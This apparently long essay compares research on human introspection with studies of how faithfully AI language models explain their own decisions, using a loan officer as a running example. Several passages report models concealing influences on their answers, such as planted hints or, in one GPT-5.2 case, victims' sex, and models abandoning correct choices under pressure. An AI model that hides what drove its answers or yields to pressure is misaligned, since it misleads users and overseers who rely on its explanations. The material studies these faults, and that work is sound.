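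However, these conditions were favourable for self-knowledge. The attributes were laid out in a table, little was at stake, and participants were told to pay attention to how they made their choices. Participants also described how they had chosen in general, across 100 decisions, whereas a refused applicant wants the reason for one decision. An officer could report her usual weights perfectly and still be wrong about a decision in which she misread the file.

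### Why both sets of results can hold

Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that participants could see in front of them, whereas Nisbett and Wilson mostly asked about influences that few people would think of as reasons, such as where the stockings lay on a table. Morris and colleagues excluded anyone who chose the option on the same side more than 80% of the time, presumably because such people were not really reading the descriptions. This also removed anyone whom position swayed that strongly. A weaker bias toward one side could have gone unnoticed, because the model had no weight for position and the researchers did not ask about it.

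A loan officer could therefore do well on one test and badly on the other. She might correctly report that income matters more to her than savings, without knowing that she refuses more people late on a Friday or that a particular accent irritates her. Her explanation may be good enough for most applicants, but not for those she refused because of the hour or their accent, who have the strongest grounds for complaint.

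Morris and colleagues point out that people may prefer not to know about their social biases, or may know and not want to say. People have little reason to hide a preference for large kitchens, so the correlation of 0.80 for homes may not carry over to decisions about people.

Researchers' errors in analysis probably also explain some of the poor self-knowledge found in older studies of this kind. Those researchers assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes in proportion to their importance, but Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of their participants did. Suppose someone picks whichever home is better on more of the attributes she cares about. A model that assumes she also considers how much better the home is on each attribute will misdescribe her, and her accurate report will look like a mistake.

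Nisbett and Wilson's individual findings still stand, but this evidence contradicts their general claim that people explain themselves no better than observers could. They might reply that they always allowed for private knowledge of some facts, such as what a person was paying attention to. On this view, a participant who remembers looking mainly at size and traffic is recalling what she paid attention to, not observing her own reasoning. This is a real disagreement about the nature of introspection, but it makes little difference to an applicant, because either way the person who made the decision can tell her something true about it that an outsider would have been less likely to work out.

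### Experts

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, but the people whom AI systems might replace are often experts. Nisbett and Wilson discuss a review by Slovic and Lichtenstein of studies, mostly of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, that compared how much people said they relied on each factor with how well that factor predicted their judgments. The psychologists diagnosed patients from their scores on a personality test, and the stockbrokers judged shares from figures such as growth potential. Every study that allowed a comparison found serious discrepancies, but almost all of the studies also found some agreement.

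Nisbett and Wilson attribute the agreement to training. A clinician learns that a high score on the schizophrenia scale indicates severe illness, and could state that rule before seeing any patients. They suggest asking a stockbroker what weights a colleague uses. If those weights predict the stockbroker's own judgments as well as the weights he reports for himself, he is repeating what stockbrokers learn. They also expect university admissions officers and car mechanics to explain their decisions reasonably accurately, because their fields have clear rules and they get feedback on whether they follow them.

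An accurate reason is equally useful to the person receiving it whether it comes from training or introspection. A loan officer who follows the bank's lending policy can explain most refusals faithfully just by knowing the policy. But her explanations fail when she departs from the policy without realising it, and those are the refusals that most need explaining.

Training helps less with automatic skills, which experts struggle to put into words, as NIST noted. Nisbett and Wilson cite the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who argued that people can make fine distinctions without being able to say what they are based on. A radiologist who recognises a tumour at a glance, for example, may be unable to explain how. The results for homes and films give little reason to expect accurate explanations here, because recognising a shape is very different from weighing nine attributes in a table. Nisbett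 and Wilson thought it obvious that people have almost no awareness of how they perceive things.

NIST's warning that putting a judgment into words can interfere with it has some experimental support. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler found in 1990 that people who described a face from memory were then worse at recognising it, and Wilson and Schooler reported in 1991 that introspection can reduce the quality of people's preferences and decisions. These findings suggest that the House of Lords committee's trade-off between explanation and accuracy could arise for people as well as for machines, though neither shows that experienced professionals are affected in the same way. A hospital that wanted both an accurate diagnosis and an explanation might let a radiologist record the diagnosis before explaining it.

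People can also misunderstand an accurate explanation, as jurors often do with the forensic testimony that NIST discussed. Suppose an examiner testifies that one person in a million would match a sample from the crime scene. A juror may take this to mean that the defendant has only a one-in-a-million chance of being innocent. But in a country of 60 million people, about 60 would match, and without other evidence the defendant is just one of them. Such misunderstandings are a good reason to test whether people understand explanations, but they are not evidence that experts lack insight into their own judgments.

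### Knowing when an explanation is wrong

People's poor explanations would do less damage if they knew which ones to distrust. NIST reported that people's confidence in a decision is at least some guide to its accuracy. Similarly, in Grassi and colleagues' experiment with photographs, participants were more likely to mention a swap if they had been more confident in their original choice. A bank could therefore have a colleague review the decisions an officer feels unsure about.

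But people seem much worse at judging their explanations of decisions than at judging the decisions themselves. When Johansson and colleagues described their experiment to the participants who had noticed nothing and asked whether they would have spotted such a swap, 84% believed that they would. Morris and colleagues gave participants questionnaires about their self-insight, and the answers did not predict how accurately participants reported their decision weights. An officer's claim that she knows her own mind therefore gives the bank little reason to trust her explanations.

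Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people feel certain about a cause when it is noticeable and plausible, whether or not it had any effect. They also point out that people rarely get feedback that would correct a mistaken explanation. Someone who blames stress for his insomnia can always find something stressful in his life, and if he sleeps well during his worst week, he can attribute it to exhaustion. Similarly, a loan officer eventually learns whether the people she approved repaid their loans, but nobody tells her whether her stated reasons were the real ones. A bank could find out by mixing invented applications into her work over several months, varying savings, income and other details independently, and then showing her how much each detail changed her decisions.

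## How AI systems do on the same tests

A bank can only infer from its loan officer's decisions how much weight she really gives each factor. Researchers can train a language model to decide by weights they have chosen, then ask it what those weights are. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this in *Self-Interpretability*, with an experiment that closely resembles the human study of homes and films. Adam Morris, the first author of the human study, also worked on the AI study.

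### Training in random preferences

Plunkett and colleagues used two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They gave each of 100 characters one kind of choice to make. Macbeth chose between flats, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options differed on five attributes, such as a flat's floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers gave every attribute a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to dislike high ceilings as to like them. The character chose whichever option had the higher weighted total. The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each character but never gave them the weights.

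To find out what the models had learned, the researchers had them make 50 new choices for each character and fitted weights to the results, much as Morris and colleagues did with people. The fitted weights closely matched the random ones, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. The researchers then asked the models to imagine choosing as Macbeth and state only how heavily they were weighing each attribute. They made each request in a new conversation so that a model could not work out the answer from its earlier choices.

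The table gives the correlations between the weights the models reported and those they used.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from models without the new preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| New preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| New preferences, after training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences the models already had | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after training in self-report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

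The first row rules out guessing from common sense about flats, because a model that had not learned Macbeth's odd tastes could not report them. To train the models in self-report, the researchers showed them the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half.

The last two rows cover 100 more characters, for whom the models had to rely on their existing ideas of what such people would like. The improvement suggests that the training taught more than a list of answers. But common sense helps with ordinary tastes, and the researchers did not check how well an outsider could have guessed these weights. In the human study, people who only watched someone else choose homes scored about 0.63, so a score of 0.71 is not in itself evidence of self-knowledge.

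### Why people's scores are not comparable

Plunkett and colleagues suggest that their trained models report weights about as accurately as people, whose best result they put at a correlation of roughly 0.80. But Morris and colleagues calculated a correlation for each person and averaged them, whereas Plunkett and colleagues pooled all 500 of a model's weights into one correlation, so the two figures measure different things. If a model reported all of Macbeth's weights 40 points too high and all of Thor's 40 points too low, each character's own correlation could still be perfect, but the pooled one would suffer. Pooling can also raise the score if some characters like nearly everything and the model reports that correctly.

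The tasks differ too. People reported their own tastes, which they had presumably had for years, while the models had to distinguish the recently acquired tastes of 100 characters. People had to report on nine attributes and the models on only five, but people had just made 100 choices and could remember some of them. People also had no correct answers to practise on, so the fairer comparison is with the models' scores before they were trained in self-report. Some of these differences favour people and others favour models, and nobody has measured how much each matters.

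### Newer models and stricter tests

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on the open Qwen3 models, which have 0.6 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Like Morris and colleagues, they scored each decider separately. Models of every size learned to choose as the characters would, but only the largest showed signs of learning to report the new preferences. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended with negative scores, so their reports tended to be the opposite of their actual preferences.

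Even the largest model learned to report its weights much later than it learned to choose by them. Early in training, its choices already followed the intended weights with a correlation of 0.82, but its reported weights correlated with its actual weights at only about 0.25. Later in training, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report its weights. A bank therefore can't assume that a model that applies its lending policy well can also describe how it does so.

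Atkinson and colleagues could also look inside the models, which researchers can't do with a loan officer. A language model processes text in a sequence of layers, and the accurate reporter relied on preference information in earlier layers than the inaccurate one did. In another experiment, they trained 32 pairs of models, each with an accurate and an inaccurate reporter of the same character's preferences. They scored how much each part of a model contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two sets of scores were more alike in the accurate reporters, with an average similarity of 0.34 compared with 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. This suggests that an accurate report draws on some of the same stored information as the choice, rather than matching it by coincidence.

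It is less clear whether the models observe themselves deciding. Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test for introspection, because training a model to have a preference might also train it to report that preference. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) likewise distinguishes stored self-knowledge from monitoring a decision as it happens. The human study had the same limitation, since it also asked people about their usual weights.

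Singh and colleagues examined stronger claims about monitoring. Earlier, Lindsey at Anthropic had altered the internal activity of Claude models to represent a particular concept, and the models sometimes reported that something had interfered with them. Singh and colleagues tested four open models and added a condition in which only the wording of the prompt pushed them towards the concept. The models often reported internal interference in this condition too. They may have detected that something was unusual without identifying what had happened inside them.

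Models also seem to do worse when the question is about their general behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' descriptions of themselves with their measured behaviour on nine tests, including tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models' answers to abstract questions about themselves scored 0.04 on average, compared with 0.16 for a generic description. Models that received their own past results as examples scored 0.19 when predicting their own behaviour, compared with 0.28 for an analyst who had the same results. These models therefore fail Nisbett and Wilson's standard, which requires a self-report to be more accurate than an observer's report.

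### Predicting the next decision

Simulatability, the basis of Zerilli's predictive test, works equally well for people and machines because it can be measured without looking inside the decision-maker or knowing its true weights. Researchers can ask an observer to predict the decision-maker's choices, first without its explanation and then with it.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this into a score that they call normalised simulatability gain:

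NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

Here A_with is the share of correct predictions with the explanation, and A_without is the share without it. Suppose an observer predicts a bank's decisions on 100 applications similar to one it refused. She gets 80 right without the bank's explanation for the refusal and 86 right with it. The explanation removed 6 of her 20 errors, so the score is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. A score of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative score would mean the explanation misled her.

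Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most cases came from real records on topics such as heart disease, income and whether an employee was likely to quit. The cases in each pair differed in at most two features. Five other language models made the predictions. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11.0% to 36.5%. They raised the accuracy of the predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

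Scores differed widely between topics, averaging 42.8% for predicting diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas about who should die in a road accident. Among the ten models for which the paper gives figures, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it avoided intervening when the numbers were equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the men died both times. Its explanation sounded reasonable but left out the sex of the people in each group, which had changed its answer. This example isn't typical. In the income data, misleading explanations were more common when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when their race or sex did.

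An explanation can help people predict a model without being faithful to it, as Zerilli's example of the reoffending tool shows. Mayne and colleagues tried to separate predictive value from faithfulness by replacing each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The original explanations scored higher in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and they take this as evidence that models have knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The evidence is good, but the advantage is small. The substitutes scored 28.0% to 33.2%, about nine-tenths as much as the originals, so most of the benefit came from reasoning that another capable model could have supplied.

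A bank could give its loan officers the same test by asking colleagues to predict an officer's decisions with and without her reasons. But Mayne and colleagues did not test any human deciders, so there is no human score to compare with their 11.0% to 36.5%. Zerilli's requirement that a machine's explanations predict no worse than a person's therefore cannot yet be applied to these results.

Their predictors were also machines, and people may get less out of the same explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4, a model from 2023, would answer yes-or-no questions that required some general knowledge. When the volunteers saw its explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalised gain of about 5%. A difference that small could be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to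 4.38 out of 5. Seeing each question a second time might account for some of this, but it is a bad sign that confidence rose so much more than accuracy. Some volunteers abandoned correct predictions because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer.

### Influences that models don't mention

Researchers also look for influences that language models fail to mention, as Nisbett and Wilson did with people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which the correct answer always came first in the prompt's worked examples. The models began favouring the first option, much as the shoppers had favoured the right-most stockings.

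In later experiments, researchers put a hint about the answer in the question so they could compare a model's answers with and without the hint and check whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Yanda Chen and colleagues found that models used such hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of cases. *Agentic Large Language Models* remarks that people do something similar. That seems right in general, but the rates for people and models are not comparable, because a researcher can ask a model the same question with and without the hint, whereas a person would remember the first attempt.

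The best models are now harder to test in this way. Mayne and colleagues argue that planted hints sway newer models less often, which leaves fewer cases in which to check whether the models admit being influenced. In its 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic wrote that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful. Resisting a crude hint helps a model decide accurately, but it doesn't show that the model would disclose a subtler influence, such as an applicant's postcode.

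Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, question the whole approach of changing the input and seeing whether the answer changes. Language models can give different answers to an identical prompt, and even removing a comma can change an answer. If an answer changes after someone inserts a hint, the content of the hint may not be responsible. Researchers can partly address this problem by running each version many times, so single comparisons deserve more distrust than large averages.

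### Does training for faithfulness generalise?

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used this kind of test to train two models with 8 billion parameters. In one example, a model is asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. Adding the word "secretly" might change its answer from wanting to help to wanting the credit. The researchers rewarded the model for mentioning the added word in its explanation if the word had changed the answer, and for leaving it out if it hadn't. They did the same with hints such as a teacher's supposed opinion.

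The correlation between the explanations' mentions of an addition and its actual influence started near zero and rose after training to between 0.40 and 0.66, depending on the model and the type of addition. It reached up to 0.69 on unfamiliar sets of questions, so the training carried over to new subjects, but it hardly carried over to new kinds of influence. A Llama model trained only on inserted words reached a correlation of 0.178 on hints, while training on hints did not carry over to inserted words. The Qwen model showed no transfer between the two.

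Cheah and colleagues warn that even the successful results may be inflated. They used the original model to label which additions changed the answer, and did not update these labels as training changed the model. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the model's decisions drifting towards the outdated labels.

They also tried training the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an addition had changed their answer. The models became fairly good at this, but still failed to mention the influence in their explanations. Grassi and colleagues' participants likewise noticed many swapped photographs without mentioning them. An omission is therefore poor evidence that a model or person lacks the information, so a bank might learn more by asking directly about a particular factor than by waiting for an explanation to include it.

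In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) found somewhat broader transfer in two older, small models. They trained the models to name the single word that had most affected a classification, then removed that word to see whether the answer changed. When the smaller model judged whether a text was positive or negative, removing the word changed the answer for 12% of its explanations before training and 30% afterwards. When the model could name several words, training raised the figure from 22% to 45%. The models also showed signs of improvement on other tasks and in other styles of explanation, such as rewriting a sentence to reverse the answer.

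Training therefore helps, but Cheah and colleagues' results are weakest for influences that nobody had thought to train for, which are the ones a bank would most want an explanation to reveal.

### Reports that follow the context

A model's self-reports can also change when the state they are supposed to describe has not. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, on a task that was impossible to complete. With every action, the models had to rate their own strain from 1 to 7. They could use a tool described as resetting their internal state, but it only returned a message saying that it had done so. After using it, they rated their strain 1.17 points lower on average. A neutral tool had a smaller effect, and telling the models to ignore the soothing language did not stop the drop in two of the four.

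This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account of people who report whatever would plausibly have affected them. The result is weaker evidence about explanations of decisions, because Szeider asked the models about a state rather than their reasons for doing something. Szeider also allows that the description might have changed some internal state that the ratings faithfully track, as when a patient accurately reports less pain after taking a sugar pill.

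A model's self-criticism can be an equally unreliable guide to how well it decides. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) showed six models three short answers to an exam question about happiness and asked them to match each to its writer, aged 17, 28 or 45. The 17-year-old had written formally, and several models usually attributed that answer to an adult. Lee then revealed the correct matches and asked the models what had led to their choices.

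DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more often than any other model. It was also the least accurate when Lee presented the texts without background, getting 23% of the matches right while reporting 88% confidence. GPT-4o was almost as inaccurate, at 25%, but mentioned stereotyping in only 2 of its 114 explanations. How often a model criticises its own judgments therefore seems to have little to do with how accurate they are.

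Lee calls these explanations "non-corrective", but the experiment could not show whether they would have led to better answers, because each session started afresh and no model had access to its earlier self-criticism. The study also used only three texts and had no human participants. Many people might also mistake a 17-year-old who writes formally for an adult, and then explain the mistake very well.

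### Swapping the choices of people and models

None of the studies considered here gives people and models the same test. Two choice-blindness experiments in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) come closest. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses and picked the better one. On four of these trials, they were then shown the response they had rejected, told it was their choice, and asked to justify it. They raised no objection to 91% of the swaps.

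One person had picked a response explaining how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The next page instead showed a response claiming that Lucifer was itself a planet, and the person praised it as specific and accurate. As in Grassi and colleagues' study, though, some people noticed a swap without saying so at the time. Nine participants who had objected to none of their swaps described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

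Wu then tested 15 language models on 200 pairs from the same collection. After a model had chosen a response and given its reasons, the next message calmly attributed the opposite choice to it and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false attribution no more than 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. When DeepSeek-V3 accepted it in a pilot, it praised a response as focused and clear after just calling the same response unhelpful and repetitive.

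The models appear to do far better than the people, but they could compare the false claim with their original choice and reasons, which were still in the conversation, while the people had to rely on memory. To match the models' conditions, Wu would have had to leave each person's written verdict on the screen.

Some models became much worse at rejecting false claims when Wu had them state their choice without giving reasons. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of false claims rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, even though the written record still included its choice. Three other models also became significantly more likely to accept false claims, while six remained almost perfect. The experiment tests people's memory of a decision, but it can only test how models use the written record, because they have no other memory of what they chose. Removing the choice as well would therefore not make the test fairer.

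The models gave in much more often when Wu described their choice correctly but told them that the other response was better and that they should reconsider. The median rate of giving in was 91.4% across the 13 models for which this condition ran as planned. Wu did not test this on people, but it is a practical problem for anyone who questions a model about a decision. A bank reviewer who asks why a model refused an applicant should give it the application and the model's original reasons, without suggesting what the answer should be.

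## Scoring AI explanations by their match with human ones

The tests in the last section mostly check a model's explanations against its own behaviour. Researchers also score a model's explanations against those that people give for the same answers. This takes little work, because people only have to mark up a collection of texts or images once, and a computer can then score any number of AI systems against their marks.

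*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is an early benchmark of this kind, built from seven existing collections of text. Its tasks include deciding whether a film review is positive or negative, checking a claim against a source, and working out from a clinical trial report whether a treatment had an effect. People marked the words or sentences that support each right answer, called the human rationale. An AI system gives its answer and picks out its own supporting words, and the benchmark measures how far the two selections overlap.

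Precision is the share of the system's chosen words that people also marked. Recall is the share of people's marked words that the system also chose. A system could get perfect recall by choosing the whole review, or high precision by choosing one safe word, so researchers usually combine the two in an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 when the selections are identical and 0 when they share nothing. DeYoung and colleagues also give credit for phrases that only partly match. They divide the number of words that two phrases share by the number that appear in either, and count a match if the result is above 0.5. If a person marks "a complete waste of time" and the system picks "waste of time", the result is 3/5, so the phrases count as a match.

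Researchers still score explanations this way. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications that proposed automatic ways of evaluating explanations, and sorted the proposals into 41 groups. The largest group, with 119 publications, compares explanations with a supposedly correct one. In 69 of these, the correct explanation comes from people. The other 50 use synthetic data, in which the researchers control what determines the answer. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a paper on detecting hate speech, uses both of the scores described above.

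### A perfect score for a false explanation

Suppose a review calls a film sequel dull, slow and a waste of an evening, and people mark "dull", "slow" and "waste" as the words that show the review is negative. A model correctly classifies the review as negative, but only because it contains the word "sequel", which appeared mostly in negative reviews in the training data.

One explanation tool lists "dull", "slow" and "waste" as the model's reasons. Its precision and recall are both 1, so its F1 is 1. Another tool lists "sequel" and "dull". People marked one of these two words, so the precision is 1/2, and the tool found one of their three words, so the recall is 1/3:

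F1 = (2 × 1/2 × 1/3) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.4

Only the lower-scoring explanation includes the word that most influenced the model's prediction. Overlap with the words people marked therefore measures how plausible an explanation is to people. The people who marked the review didn't know what had influenced the model, and neither did the birders who judged the bird classifier's explanations.

DeYoung and colleagues make the same point, and their benchmark tests faithfulness separately. Its comprehensiveness test, which is like the deletion test in NIST's final report, removes the words an explanation lists and measures how much the model's confidence falls. Suppose the model is 90% confident that the review is negative. If removing "dull", "slow" and "waste" leaves it 90% confident, the explanation that matched people's marks scores 0. If removing "sequel" and "dull" lowers its confidence to 30%,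 the explanation that named "sequel" scores 0.6. A second test, sufficiency, keeps only the listed words and measures how much confidence falls.

Their results also showed that a more plausible explanation can be less faithful. They compared LIME with explanations based on attention weights, which are numbers inside a model that set how much it draws on each word. The attention-based explanations matched the human rationales better in five of the seven collections, but LIME had the better comprehensiveness score in all seven. On film reviews, the attention-based explanations scored 0.417 for agreement with people, LIME scored 0.280, and random word scores got 0.259. LIME was therefore little better than chance at picking the words people had marked in these reviews, even though it was more faithful to the model.

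Deletion tests also have problems. If "sequel" appears twice in the review and either mention is enough for the model, deleting one changes nothing, so an explanation that lists only one mention would score 0 for comprehensiveness but perfectly for sufficiency. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), different measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A bank that gave up overlap scores would still have to decide which faithfulness test to rely on.

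Synthetic data partly avoids this problem. For example, researchers can insert a trigger into an image to change the model's answer, then check whether the explanation points to the trigger. But Dembinsky and colleagues warn that even synthetic datasets sometimes allow more than one valid reason for an answer.

### Right for the wrong reasons

Overlap scores are most valuable when they expose a model that reaches the right answer for a bad reason. The film model will misjudge a sequel that critics love, just as the classifier that relied on snow would misjudge a husky photographed in snow. Ordinary accuracy tests might miss this flaw if most of the sequels in the test data are also bad, but a low overlap score would give someone a reason to investigate.

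However, this only works if the explanation is faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues note that someone who sees an odd explanation can't tell whether the fault lies with the model or with the explanation tool. An unfaithful explanation that looks good can do more harm, because a perfect overlap score would reassure people about a model that was relying on "sequel". Dembinsky and colleagues also note that the method assumes an accurate model uses the intended reasons, and they cite advice to score only answers that are correct and confident, as the film model's answer is.

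Overlap is more informative when a model has to choose its evidence before it answers. DeYoung and colleagues tested models with two parts, a selector that picks out some of the words and a classifier that decides from those words alone. They treat the selected words as faithful by construction, so a low overlap score suggests a problem with the model itself. In one model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, training the selector on human rationales raised the selector's overlap score (F1) from 0.379 to 0.692. The score for the model's answers rose only from 0.903 to 0.917. The selector still reads the whole text, however, so it might pick "dull" because it had detected "sequel", and the selected words would then not show what led to the answer.

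### Do faithful explanations look more human?

If faithful explanations tended to resemble human ones, a high overlap score would be some evidence of faithfulness. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) report such a pattern in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, which tested ten language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model classified a text, edited it as little as possible to try to change its own answer, and then classified the new version. The researchers counted the rewrite as faithful if the answer changed. On two ERASER datasets, they also measured what share of the edits fell on words that people had marked.

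Faithfulness and overlap both rose with model size. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model changed its own answer in 4% of attempts and the largest in 89%, while the share of edits on marked words rose from 33% to 50%. Across all settings, size had a rank correlation of 0.87 with faithfulness and 0.78 with overlap.

Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that faithful self-explanations are also more human-aligned. But they don't report a direct correlation between the two scores, and one could arise because both are linked to model size. Among schoolchildren, for example, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age, but it wouldn't be a good test of reading. The result does suggest that larger models rely more on the evidence people would use, or are better at finding it, at least in these two tasks. It doesn't show that when a model gives two explanations, the one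 that overlaps more with human explanations is more faithful.

Both measures are also fairly lenient. A rewrite that replaced "dull" and "sequel" would count as faithful because it changed the film model's answer, even though only one of the edits mattered. The overlap score measures only precision, so a model that edited just one word would get a perfect score if that word was marked.

Overlap and faithfulness scores can diverge under one way of prompting the models. Kalyvas and colleagues had each model list the words behind its answer and then edit only those words. This gave the highest overlap of the three prompting methods in 15 of 20 settings. Compared with a plain prompt, it raised faithfulness in 11 settings and lowered it in nine, although the researchers say simply that it lowered faithfulness. Their description best fits the three largest Qwen models, where overlap rose and faithfulness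 fell on both tasks. When the 32-billion-parameter model rewrote film reviews, the share of its edits on marked words rose from 42.5% to 60.2%, while the share of rewrites that changed its answer fell from 92.0% to 82.4%. A developer who chose prompts by overlap would have picked the less faithful explanations.

### Human rationales as an answer key

An overlap score also depends on the quality of the human rationale. In *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, Tan (2021) argues that researchers have been too quick to treat human explanations as correct answers.

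People disagree about which words to mark. DeYoung and colleagues compared individual annotators' marks with the majority's or with existing ones, and found average F1 scores from 0.62 for yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages to 0.87 for checking claims, with 0.80 for film reviews. A system that scored 0.80 on film reviews would agree with people roughly as well as they agree with one another, and it is unclear what a higher score would add. *Disagreeing Rationales* partly addresses this by adding a graded score that accounts for how many annotators marked each word.

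The score also depends on the instructions given to annotators. Tan notes that one group of researchers asked annotators for the most important words that would tell someone to see a film, while another asked for all the words that reflect the sentiment. Annotators asked for the most important words in the invented review might mark only "waste". The F1 of the explanation that lists "dull", "slow" and "waste" would then fall from 1 to 0.5, although neither the explanation nor the model had changed. Some answers leave annotators with nothing to mark. For example, no particular words show that a comment contains no personal attack.

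Human rationales also leave out steps. Tan classes marked words as evidence rather than explanation, because they don't show how the evidence leads to the answer. One of Tan's examples is the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. One sentence of the evidence names the album and the next gives July 1, 1997 as the date "it" came out, so the reader has to work out that "it" is the album.

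Written explanations can include such steps, but people often skip them. One annotator had to explain why a sentence about men who appear to be attending a gay pride festival implies that men are attending a festival. The annotator wrote only that the men were attending the festival. Written explanations are also harder to score. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that overlap measures may not suit them, because there is no correct explanation to compare them with.

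Tan adds that annotators may not know why they gave an answer, citing evidence that people misreport their reasons. This is less of a problem for film reviews, because "dull" counts against a film whether or not it influenced the annotator. In Babic and colleagues' terms, the marked words can be good normative reasons for an answer even if they weren't the annotator's motivating reasons.

The problem is bigger when annotators don't reliably know the right answer. Tan distinguishes tasks in which a model imitates human judgments from tasks in which it predicts something else, such as the effect of a medical treatment. Predicting loan defaults is a task of the second kind. Underwriters can mark the lines that would lead them to refuse an applicant, but they are sometimes wrong about who will default. If a model found a better predictor, its explanation would score lower for including it.

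### Asking people whether they like an explanation

Researchers can also skip the human rationale and ask people to rate the AI's explanation directly. Supporters rightly argue that people need explanations they can use, and that a faithful list of words may not help them.

In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people about how they spot fake online reviews. They then instructed a language model to explain a fake-review detector's decisions using the cues these people had mentioned, such as whether the reviewer describes a real experience. In a separate study, 166 people rated these explanations higher than highlighted words for understandability, satisfaction and trust. But because the language model was told to focus on cues that people already use, it could write a convincing explanation even if the detector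 had relied on something else, and the ratings would not reveal this.

Ratings may not even show whether an explanation contains useful information. Two experiments tested this with placebic explanations, which look like explanations but tell people nothing new, like the photocopier user's excuse of having to make copies. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), people practised chess puzzles with an AI agent that recommended moves, then solved more puzzles alone. During practice, some people received useful explanations, such as that a pawn move attacks the king and rook at once. Some received placebic ones, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and some received none.

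In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), the same researchers gave 189 people a similar test about the best age to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. A useful explanation might be that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. A placebic one might be that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run.

| Explanations during practice | Chess score (higher is better) | Pension error in years (lower is better) |
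|---|---|---|
| None | 0.110 | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 0.102 | 3.05 |
| Useful | 0.129 | 2.52 |

The chess score rewards people for solving puzzles quickly and in few moves. In both experiments, people who had practised with useful explanations did significantly better than those who had practised with placebic ones, but the two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction. In the pension experiment, their satisfaction with the agent was statistically equivalent, within a margin of half a point on a seven-point scale. The satisfaction ratings alone would have given no reason to prefer the useful explanations.

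Shymanski and colleagues expected people to find placebic explanations more satisfying than none, but they didn't, so the experiments don't show that people like any explanation they get. Useful explanations had a significant benefit over none for the bonuses people earned in the pension test, but not for their average error or for the chess scores.

Some of the ratings were informative. In the pension experiment, people who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.32), although this may only mean that people who did well gave the agent some of the credit. Satisfaction with the agent had no significant correlation with errors, which is not very surprising because two of the three statements that measured it were about enjoyment.

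Both experiments tested how much people learned, not whether they could recognise an unfaithful explanation. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and the placebic ones were true but uninformative. But the game-playing study that Buckner cites gives little reason to expect that people would detect unfaithfulness any better when rating explanations.

### Four tests for medical devices

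In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration propose scoring these qualities separately. Their framework for medical devices that use AI has four tests. Consistency is whether the explanation stays similar when the input changes slightly, for instance because a patient moved during a scan. Plausibility is how well the explanation matches what experts would point to. Fidelity is their word for faithfulness. Usefulness is whether the explanation helps clinicians do their task, which only a study with clinicians can establish.

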